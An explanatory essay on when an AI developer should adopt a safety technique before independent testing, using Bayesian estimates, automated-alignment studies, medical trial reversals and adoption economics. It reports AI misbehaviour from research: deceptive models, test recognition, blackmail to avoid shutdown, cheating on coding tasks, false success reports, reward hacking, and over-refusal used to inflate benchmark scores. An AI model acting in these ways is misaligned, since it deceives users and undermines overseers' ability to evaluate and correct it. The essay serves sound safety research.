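# Adopting an AI Safety Technique Before Its Efficacy Is Independently Confirmed

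## The choice a developer faces

AI developers use many methods to keep their systems from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release, monitor them in use and restrict what they can access. Researchers keep proposing new methods, and often only a method's inventors have shown that it works. A developer who hears of a new method must decide whether to use it immediately, have it tested first or not use it.

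Suppose a company builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rival offers it a training method that the rival says makes models deceive people less. The rival tried the method on its own models, scored the results with its own tests and found a large drop in lying. The company knows that its own models sometimes mislead users, so it would like the method to work, but nobody except the rival has tried it.

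Two papers describe methods of this sort. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers had language models act as customer-service agents with an incentive to lie about what a customer could claim. They then trained some models toward honesty with best-of-N fine-tuning, in which a model writes several replies and is trained further on the best of them. Deception fell significantly, but the training experiments covered only a few models, all open-weight (anyone can download and modify them), and the customer was simulated. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) over whole conversations. It starts from the concern that standard safety training may not remove deception, since earlier studies found deceptive behaviour that survived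 it.

### Terms

A safety technique is a method of training, testing, monitoring or restricting an AI system to reduce the harm it does. Examples include the rival's anti-deception training, a separate program that reads a model's answers and blocks some of them, and a rule that keeps a model off the internet.

The efficacy of a technique is how much it reduces the harm it targets in the systems and conditions where the developer will use it. Tests often measure something narrower. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that after models were trained on dialogues graded for deception, their lies succeeded more often in one set of dialogues, with no clear change in how often they lied when they had an incentive to. An audit that only counted lies could have missed the higher success rate. The rival's results may have the same gap, and a model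 that lies half as often but far more convincingly is not obviously safer for its users.

Independent confirmation is a test of efficacy by people who did not create the technique, do not gain from its success, and do not share the originators' data, code or evaluation flaws. Separate data and code matter because an outside team that runs the originators' test script on the originators' dialogues will probably get the same result, including any mistakes.

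Outside tests seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave acceptably by human standards. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie classified the papers alone and the sample is small. He estimates that the true share of papers with outside verification could be as high as 28%, which would still be a minority.

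The company's own engineers could also test the method. They did not create it, and if they write their own dialogues and scoring rules, they avoid the rival's errors. But a company that hopes a good result will let it release a model sooner benefits from the technique's success. Its test deserves more weight than the rival's but less than a disinterested outsider's.

A developer adopts a technique by using it, and relies on it by dropping another safeguard or taking a risk because of it. The company adopts the rival's method when it trains a model with it. It relies on the method if it then switches off the program that checks answers for falsehoods, or lets the model advise hospital patients, which it would have considered too risky before. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warned that some alignment work might create a false sense of security, leading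 people to skip steps they would otherwise take to reduce risk. If a developer relies on a technique that has no effect on a model, the model's users can therefore end up worse off.

### Three questions about whether it works

A developer needs to know whether a safety technique works at all, whether it works on the developer's own models, and whether it will work on the next generation of those models. Evidence can be strong on one of these points and weak or missing on the others.

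The rival's method may have reduced lying, or the reported drop may come from chance, from a flawed scoring rule or from models that learned to recognise the test and behave well during it. Another team could settle much of this by repeating the experiment on the same models with fresh dialogues and its own scoring.

A sound result on the rival's models may not hold for the company's, because developers train on different data and in different ways. *LH-Deception* (2025) measured deception in 11 leading models over long simulated working relationships, in which one model performed a series of tasks and another supervised it. The amount of deception varied between models, rose when events put the performing model under pressure, and seemed to depend partly on how the developers had trained it. Short tests miss deception that builds up over a long interaction. If the rival tested only short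 conversations and the company sells agents that work for hours, the rival's results are weak evidence about the company's product.

A technique's originators can supply some of the missing evidence themselves by testing it on more models. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) presents a safety technique that trains image-reading models on threatening pictures. After experiments on two families of models, its originators tried it on two more models that shared no major components with the earlier ones. The share of attacks that got past the models' safety training fell from 37.0% to 7.2% on one and from 49.8% to 17.6% on the other. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to one design, but it is not independent confirmation. The originators ran their own procedure and chose the test, and a flaw in either could produce the same apparent success on every model.

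A developer also cannot test a technique on its next generation of models, because they do not exist yet. Newer models are not reliably safer than older ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how often attacks succeeded against thirteen families of models. Three models from the second half of 2025 did worse than a Llama model released more than a year earlier. Those models came from different companies, so the comparison cannot show that any particular technique stopped working. The paper's second finding is more relevant to the developer's problem, because it shows that further training can make a model less safe. DeepSeek had made a set of smaller models by training existing ones to imitate its R1 model, and these were consistently less safe than the models it had started from.

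There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviewed the main alignment methods and judged all but one of them prone to failures of generalisation, in which a model behaves well in situations like those it was trained on and badly in others. More capable models will presumably meet more unfamiliar situations. The paper describes its analysis as tentative and does not say how often such failures will happen. Guest and colleagues recommended that researchers routinely state whether a technique will still help as systems become more capable. The company could first ask the rival for such a statement.

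### Five options

The company can refuse the method. It then keeps its existing safeguards, spends nothing and faces the same risk as before. Refusal makes sense if the method is expensive or interferes with a safeguard that already works, and the company can reconsider if someone later publishes a convincing test.

A developer can wait for an independent test before deciding whether to adopt the technique. Waiting differs from refusing only if somebody is going to run the test, so the developer may have to pay for one or give outsiders access to its models. Until the result comes in, users get no benefit from a technique that may well work.

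The company can also adopt the method and test it at the same time. It might train two copies of a model that differ only in the rival's method, release the one that had the extra training and ask an outside group to compare the two. Users get any benefit immediately, and the company learns whether the method helped. This works only if the company is able and willing to reverse course. Guest and colleagues advised developers to keep the ability to change how or whether they deploy a system if signs of serious alignment problems appear. Training can't easily be removed from a model the way a monitoring program can be switched off, so the company has to keep the version without the training and be ready to return to it.

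A developer could also add the method to its existing safeguards without planning to test it, paying for it in the hope that it helps. If the method does nothing, the risk stays the same as long as nobody at the company behaves differently because of it. This condition is harder to meet than it seems, because managers who believe they have dealt with deception may approve uses of the model that they would once have rejected. The company would then be relying on the method without having decided to.

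Finally, the company can replace an existing safeguard with the method. Safeguards cost money and slow products down, so a cheaper substitute is appealing. But the company then relies on the method from the first day, and if the method fails, the company loses protection it used to have. This is the clearest case of displacement, which means removing, weakening or not buying other safeguards because a new technique is in place.

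In practice the options overlap. A company that tests the technique while adopting it still has to decide whether to keep its older safeguards on during the test, and a company that has added the technique without testing it can commission a test a year later.

### Why the choice arises in late 2026

In September 2026 the leading developers said publicly that they were working together on safety. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a common standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the companies had been in contact for several weeks and did not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working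 With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airlines as a precedent.

Some of the proposals would make independent confirmation easier. Amodei wanted developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to this at once and OpenAI said it would follow. The standards body, which the three companies tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the hoped-for launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027 and noted that the body's enforcement powers remained unclear. Auditors certified by a body that the developers founded would count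 as independent only if they gained nothing from a favourable result.

It is less clear who would carry out the tests. 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners had not agreed on whether the new body should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, now does some of this testing, but some of the planners thought it might have too few resources. In November, Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that Washington's AI safety watchdog had no head.

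These plans concern standards and tests. Exchanging training methods would go further, but the companies have been moving in that direction. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to probe each other's systems for weaknesses, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which Claims Journal also described, would let AI companies share information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems without breaking antitrust law. Companies that tell each other how their models fail will probably also discuss how they try to fix them. Offers like the rival's could then become common before there are enough outsiders to check them.

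### A numerical example

The table compares the options using invented numbers for the risk, per year, that the developer's systems cause serious harm. A real developer would struggle to estimate any of these numbers.

| What the developer does | Risk if the technique works | Risk if it does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its existing safeguards and does not adopt | 10% | 10% |
| Adds the technique to its existing safeguards | 5% | 10% |
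| Replaces an existing safeguard with the technique | 8% | 20% |

If the technique works, adding it to the older safeguards halves the risk, while using it to replace one of them reduces the risk by much less. If it does not work, adding it leaves the developer no worse protected than before, but replacing a safeguard with it doubles the original risk.

The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the technique works on its own current models. This estimate depends on how often untested results of this kind hold up. Whether or not the technique works, adopting it would take engineers' time and computing power, and may make the models less useful. The developer considers these drawbacks, taken together, about as bad as a rise in the yearly risk from 10% to 11%.

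The example treats efficacy as all or nothing. A real technique might reduce the risk to 7% or 9%, or help against one kind of deception but not another.

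## How far to believe a result nobody else has tested

The developer in the numerical example gives the rival's technique a 40% chance of working. That estimate comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. To use it, the developer has to estimate how often new techniques work, how often a working technique produces a strong published result, and how often a useless one does.

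### From a published result to 40%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of proposed safety techniques would work on the developer's own models, and that a strong published result appears for 80% of the techniques that work and 30% of those that don't. A working technique can fail to get a strong result because its inventors tested it badly or on too few examples. One that doesn't work can get a strong result through luck, a flaw in the test, or because its inventors tried many versions and published the best.

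Out of 1,000 proposed techniques, 200 then work and 800 do not. Strong results appear for 160 of the 200 and for 240 of the 800. That makes 400 techniques with strong results, of which 160, or 40%, work. The same calculation as a formula is:

P(works, given a strong result) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

The publication doubles the developer's confidence, but the technique is still more likely to be useless than to work. Much of the remaining doubt comes from the 30% chance that a useless technique would produce strong results. If that chance were only 10%, the same publication would justify 67% confidence, and if it were 60%, only 25%.

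The starting figure matters just as much. After a positive result, a developer who thinks that 10% of new techniques work should end up 23% confident that the tested one does, and a developer who thinks that half of them work should end up 73% confident. Nobody knows the figure for AI safety. Estimating it would require retesting a large sample of published techniques, and Navaie found no outside verification in any of the ten papers he examined. A developer should therefore run the calculation with several starting figures and see whether its decision changes.

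### What an outside test adds

Suppose that an outside team tests the technique on the developer's models, and that 90% of techniques that work pass the test, as do 10% of those that don't (these numbers are invented too). If the technique passes, the developer's confidence that it works rises from 40% to 86%. If it fails, that confidence drops to 7%. The table shows the same 1,000 techniques at each step.

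| Group of techniques | Work | Do not work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposed techniques | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those with a strong published result | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Of these, those that pass an independent test | 144 | 24 | 86% |
| Of these, those that fail an independent test | 16 | 216 | 7% |

Passing the outside test is stronger evidence than a strong publication because a useless technique is less likely to achieve it. A working technique is nine times as likely as a useless one to pass the outside test, but less than three times as likely to produce a strong publication.

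This calculation assumes that the outside test and the originators' test go wrong for unrelated reasons, which may not hold for a repeat of the originators' experiment. Suppose that, of the 240 useless techniques with strong results, 160 got them because of a flaw in the originators' test and 80 got them by luck. A team that builds a new experiment around the same flawed test will pass all 160 again, along with about 8 of the lucky ones. The repeat then passes 168 of the 240 useless techniques, or 70%, compared with 90% of the working ones, so a pass raises the developer's belief that a technique works only from 40% to 46%.

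A failed repeat would still lower belief in the technique to 18%, because a technique that fails even a test biased in its favour probably does nothing.

Shared flaws of this kind do occur. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of AI models, describes Anthropic's misalignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% misaligned, but it had become much better at recognising tests. To avoid being misled by the same 0%, an outside team would have needed tests that the model could not tell apart from ordinary use, or a way to look inside the model for signs that it recognised the test.

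### The best of many tries

A strong result also means less if the originators tried many techniques and reported only the best one. Suppose a laboratory tests 150 useless methods, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck. The chance that all 150 fail is 0.99^150, or about 22%. So the chance that at least one passes is about 78%, even though any single pass looks like a one-in-a-hundred event.

Suppose the rival found its technique this way, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one of the 150 works. Even if a working technique were certain to rank first with a strong score, seeing that score would raise the company's estimate only to 24%. The company should therefore ask how many methods the rival tried. It may not get a useful answer, since an inventor who dropped dozens of variants over a year may not count them as part of one search.

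Even when a method works, selection also exaggerates how well it performs. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. A company that adopts a method selected this way will usually get less improvement than advertised.

Testing the winner again largely rules out luck, because a useless method that won by chance has only a 1% chance of passing a second, unrelated test. But a large search will also turn up methods that exploit a flaw in the test, and these will keep passing as long as the flaw remains.

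### A study of automated researchers

AI agents have made such searches cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. The study came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program in August 2026. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

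For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked side by side for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A second AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

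The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark showed no improvement. The table lists the best result they report for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
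|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
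| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

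With this many attempts, some high scores would appear by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods were useless and had an even chance of winning each comparison, this would happen about once in a thousand studies, so luck is a poor explanation for the overall result.

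A shared flaw is harder to rule out because some of the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a collection the agents were already using, and for privacy it was another part of a visible benchmark.

The researchers then ran behavioural audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and holds conversations with the model. For each behaviour, they audited whichever of the leading methods had scored best on the hidden benchmark. They had not used audit results to choose methods, so luck in the earlier scores could not carry over to the audits. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every behaviour and conversation length, and kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

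The comparison with people is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the agents could see their scores and revise their ideas many times, while the people could not. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

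Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement on the leaderboard carried over to the audits. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on the audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference small enough to be noise. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The later gains on the leaderboard added little safety, at least for these two behaviours. A company could probably have picked a mid-ranked method and done about as well.

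The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model so that random variation might give it a higher score. One of these repeats reached the top three for its behaviour, though none of the flagged methods became the one the study reported.

The most useful finding for a developer is that, in the experiments with fewer tests, gains on one benchmark mostly did not carry over to others. The researchers had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse by 11.9% on a third. Three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, all improved their own scores, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero. Many of their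 methods raised a score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, until a separate check ruled those methods out.

If the company's rival used only one deception test, a large improvement on that test is weak evidence. An improvement across several different tests, followed by success on one the rival had set aside, would be much stronger evidence.

Even so, the study does not independently confirm the agents' methods. The same team chose the benchmarks, ran the search and conducted the audits, and Claude models served as inventors, auditors and judges. If Claude models tend to overlook a certain kind of deception, the methods could leave it in place and the audits would miss it. Outsiders could check for this, since the team published its code and benchmarks.

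The check for side effects was also insensitive. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but these drops passed the check because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

Chen and colleagues also made an early attempt on a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training it on data produced by Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. In this experiment, however, the agent was optimising for the Petri audit itself, so the audit was no longer a held-out test and the 65% should be trusted less than the audit results for the smaller models.

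### When training on the test spoils it

Training on cases that resemble a test can produce a good score without making the model much safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI did not misbehave.

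The misbehaviour rate on the original tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It dropped to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with more training data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it weakens developers' ability to detect misalignment while doing little to reduce it in general.

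Suppose the company uses a blackmail test to decide whether a model is fit for release. If it then trains the model on many similar scenarios, the test result will improve but will no longer be a good guide to how the model behaves in other situations. The model will be little safer than before, and the company will have lost one way of checking its safety. This leads directly to false assurance, the belief that a system is safer than it is.

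Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognised its tests, is a real example. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Other training carried over better. The researchers trained Claude to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas, rather than placing Claude in the dilemmas itself. This improved results on the blackmail-type tests as much as training on the lookalike dilemmas did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on the broader audit. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of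 training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

So a technique can generalise, but a developer can't tell whether it does from the test it was built to pass. These results match those of Chen and colleagues, whose methods transferred when they had to satisfy several different benchmarks but not when they had to satisfy only one. The two studies used very different models and training, so their agreement makes the pattern more credible.

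Kutasov and colleagues developed their methods with Anthropic's own training systems and tests. They caution that other organisations may find that undocumented details matter or that their models respond differently. This applies directly to the company and its rival.

In December, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains a team's research plans and gives no failure rate, but it comes from people who study these models closely and have little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their employer's methods.

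Lindsey also points out that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A test that relies on reading a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more than it used to. If so, the outside test in the numerical example would fail fewer than 90% of useless techniques, and a pass would justify less than 86% confidence that the technique works.

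### Can objective tests prevent confident mistakes?

Developers may soon receive whole bodies of safety research from AI agents, along with an assessment of whether the next model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that such an assessment could be persuasive and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

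Researchers want to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They can't measure this directly without giving a possibly dangerous model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the model's behaviour in the world. They have no known correct answers to check that judgement against, and people may be systematically bad at it.

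Agents that learn from human approval will make some of the same mistakes. They will also learn to produce work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Agents can make mistakes no person would think to look for, and they produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush. Later experiments usually expose such errors in other sciences, but an AI developer might discover one only after releasing a dangerous model.

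Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. If ten papers each suggest a model is safe but all depend on the same mistaken assumption, a reader who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. In the numerical example, passing three outside tests whose errors are unrelated raises the developer's belief that the technique works from 40% to 99.8%. If the tests share all their weaknesses, so that the technique always passes or fails all three together, they count as one test and belief should rise only to 86%. That leaves a 14% chance that the technique is useless, instead of 0.2%.

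Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measuring how often this happens, though they do point to errors that current models make. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about harder tasks, where nobody can check the answer.

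Chen and colleagues reply that their study avoids the danger because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. This is partly right. The agents could raise their scores only by changing a model's behaviour on questions they had never seen, not by writing a persuasive paper, and the improvement then appeared in audits and on larger models. This is much better evidence than a reviewer's opinion for a narrow claim, such as that a certain method reduces lying by a small model in certain kinds of test.

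But the single-benchmark experiments show the limits of the reply. The 70.9% score was as objective as any other in the study, yet it was useless for predicting results on other prompt-injection tests. Chen and colleagues discovered this because they had more benchmarks to try. They also report that it is hard to predict which benchmarks will lead to methods that transfer. Objective grading still left people to choose the benchmarks, and that judgement is fallible. They approved each one after inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand.

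The reply also does not address the larger part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with the step from test results to a decision that a model is safe enough to release, and no benchmark measures that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, that their tests are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that rare or unknown failures have no benchmark. The two groups therefore disagree less than it first appears. A developer can put considerable trust in an automated search to find methods that lower a well-chosen set of scores, but it still has to judge whether lower scores make its product safe.

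### Evidence from medicine

AI safety has no record of how often its techniques hold up, whereas doctors have run controlled trials for decades and can count how many treatments failed in them.

*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice doctors had already adopted. In 146 of the 363, or 40%, the practice was either no better or worse than the older or simpler care it had replaced. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

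New treatments did better, with 756 of the 981 articles that tested one (77%) finding that it improved on existing care. But most new treatments have passed earlier tests by the time they reach a large trial in a leading journal, and many others have failed along the way, so the 77% doesn't show that new treatments usually work. The 40% failure rate among retested practices is distorted too, because researchers have more reason to retest a practice they already doubt and journal editors like surprising results. The share of all medical practices that would fail a good test may well be lower.

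Neither percentage can replace the invented 20% in the example, but the record does show that wide use by trained professionals is poor evidence that something works. Doctors had been using those 146 practices confidently, often for years. A company that hears other AI developers have adopted the rival's technique should ask whether any of them tested it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a treatment can improve a measurement while harming the patient. Heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so doctors reasonably expected them to save lives and prescribed them before any large trial had tested whether they did.

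The CAST investigators first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra heartbeats were suppressed to continue with a drug or receive a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo (3.5%). More patients died on the drugs even though the drugs had suppressed their extra heartbeats, which was the effect doctors could measure.

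An AI safety technique could fail in the same way, for instance by leaving a model with fewer but more convincing lies. Some of the agents' methods made matters worse in a simpler way. For deception, one method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored slightly above zero on the benchmarks but got 8.1 on the audit, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The numerical example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that adding a useless technique keeps the risk at 10%. A real developer should allow for some chance that the technique itself raises the risk.

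AI tests have both advantages and disadvantages compared with drug trials. A developer can put a model with the technique and one without it through thousands of identical conversations, which no doctor can do with patients, so AI tests should be faster and less noisy. But a model can detect a test and behave better during it, while a heart patient can't make their heart healthier for the length of a trial. Developers also replace their models within months, while the human body changes little over decades, so the results of a drug trial stay useful for longer.

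The biggest difference is that AI developers cannot always count the harm they want to prevent. CAST settled the question because deaths are unambiguous and common enough among heart patients to compare after ten months. The company could run a similar trial for everyday deception by giving some users the version with the extra training and others the version without it, then counting how many in each group acted on false information. Nobody can make such a count for a rare catastrophe, so the developer has to judge the technique by substitute measures, as doctors judged encainide and flecainide before the trial.

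## What waiting costs and what it buys

A developer that waits for an independent test avoids spending resources on a technique that does nothing. But if the technique works, people go without its protection until the result comes in. Firms face the same trade-off when considering whether to buy a new technology of uncertain value, and economists have worked out when a firm should stop testing and decide.

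### McCardle's two thresholds

*Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology* (McCardle, 1985) models a firm that doesn't know whether a new technology will be profitable. The firm starts with an estimate of the benefit. In each period it can adopt the technology at a fixed cost, reject it for good, or pay a smaller sum for more evidence. If it buys evidence, it revises its estimate by Bayes' rule and faces the same choice in the next period.

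The best policy has two thresholds. The firm adopts the technology once its estimate rises above the upper one, rejects it once the estimate falls below the lower one, and keeps testing in between. When the estimate is very high, another test is unlikely to lower it enough to change the decision, so testing would mostly delay the benefit. When the estimate is very low, another test is just as unlikely to raise it enough. Evidence is most valuable in the middle, where a single result could change the decision.

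The middle range shrinks over time. As evidence accumulates, each new test changes the estimate less and so is less worth paying for. The upper threshold falls and the lower one rises, both approaching the cost of adoption. A firm that has to pay for its evidence will therefore eventually stop testing.

In symbols, the value of having the choice with k periods left is

V(k) = max { 0, B − K, −c + δ × E[V(k − 1)] }

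Here 0 is the value of rejecting, B is the expected benefit, K is the cost of adoption and c is the cost of one round of evidence. E[V(k − 1)] is the average value of the choice after the next result, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. The firm picks the largest of the three terms.

A manager who follows this rule perfectly will still sometimes adopt an unprofitable technology and sometimes reject a profitable one, because the firm stops gathering information while it still has doubts. Resolving those doubts would cost more than the occasional mistake.

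*Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption* (Ulu and Smith, 2009) gives an example of how large these errors can be. A buyer can read five reports on a technology in each of up to three periods. The technology's benefit equals the chance that a report is positive, and adopting it costs 0.5, so it is worth having only if more than half of all reports would be positive. The buyer starts with no idea where between 0 and 1 the benefit lies. The best policy is to read five reports, then reject the technology if at most one is positive, adopt it if at least three are, and read more if two are.

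A technology with a benefit of 0.4 isn't worth adopting, but the buyer will adopt it about 32% of the time, because it will get three or more positive reports out of five. A technology with a benefit of 0.6 is worth adopting, but the buyer will reject it about 9% of the time, because it will get one positive report or none. So a developer that adopts a useless safety technique may still have made a reasonable decision.

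McCardle assumed that the expected benefit sums up the firm's beliefs and that the technology stays the same while the firm investigates. Ulu and Smith allow any probability distribution over the benefit, any kind of evidence, and a technology that gets better or worse in the meantime. There are still two thresholds if better technologies tend to produce more favourable evidence. If the technology can change, the firm must also not expect better versions to improve more than worse ones. The thresholds can now depend on the firm's initial beliefs and on every result so far.

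Ulu and Smith also work out what moves the thresholds. Cheaper tests, more accurate tests and good prospects for the technology's next version all widen the range in which the buyer should keep testing. A lower adoption cost makes the buyer adopt sooner. Improving a bad technology can leave the buyer worse off, because one that is only slightly bad takes longer to identify and is easier to adopt by mistake.

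### The price of three months

In the invented numerical example, the developer is 40% confident that the rival's technique works. If it adopts the technique, it will add it to its existing safeguards and use the resulting model for one year. The drawbacks of adopting are as bad as 1 percentage point of yearly risk. In the first version of the example, they occur in full at adoption and can't be reversed.

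Adopting now has a 40% chance of cutting the year's risk by 5 points, an expected reduction of 2.0 points. The downsides of adopting offset 1.0 point of that, leaving a net benefit of 1.0 point.

Now suppose the developer can wait three months for a perfect test, which every working technique passes and every useless one fails. The technique has a 40% chance of passing. If it passes, the developer adopts it. Nine months of protection add 3.75 points and adoption subtracts 1, for a net gain of 2.75. If it fails, the developer doesn't adopt it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.1 points, slightly more than adopting now. If the same test takes six months, only six months of protection remain, and waiting is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points.

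The value of confirmation is the expected gain from choosing after a test result instead of before it, minus the expected loss from the delay. A perfectly accurate test result saves the developer 1 point in the 60% of cases where the technique does nothing, for an expected gain of 0.6 points. Each month of delay loses a twelfth of the expected 2.0-point reduction, or about 0.17 points. A three-month delay loses 0.5 points, so the value of confirmation is 0.1. A six-month delay loses 1.0 point, so the value is −0.4. The gain and the loss are equal at a delay of 3.6 months.

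Real tests make mistakes. With the earlier 90/10 test, which passes 90% of working techniques and 10% of useless ones, the technique has a 36% chance of working and passing and a 6% chance of being useless and passing, for a 42% chance of passing overall. Waiting three months for this test is worth 0.36 × 3.75 − 0.42 × 1 = 0.93.

| What the developer does (one-off cost) | Expected value, in points of yearly risk |
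|---|---|
| Adopts now | 1.0 |
| Waits three months for a perfect test | 1.1 |
| Waits six months for a perfect test | 0.6 |
| Waits three months for the 90/10 test | 0.93 |

The developer should therefore adopt the technique now if the 90/10 test is the only one available and takes three months, even though a failed test would have cut its confidence to 7%. It should wait for that test only if the result will arrive within about two and a half months.

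In this case, McCardle's thresholds for a three-month 90/10 test are 37% and 4%. The developer should adopt at once if it is more than 37% confident that the technique works, and give up if it is less than 4% confident. Below 4%, the test isn't worth waiting for because even a pass would leave the developer's confidence under 27%, too low to justify nine months of use.

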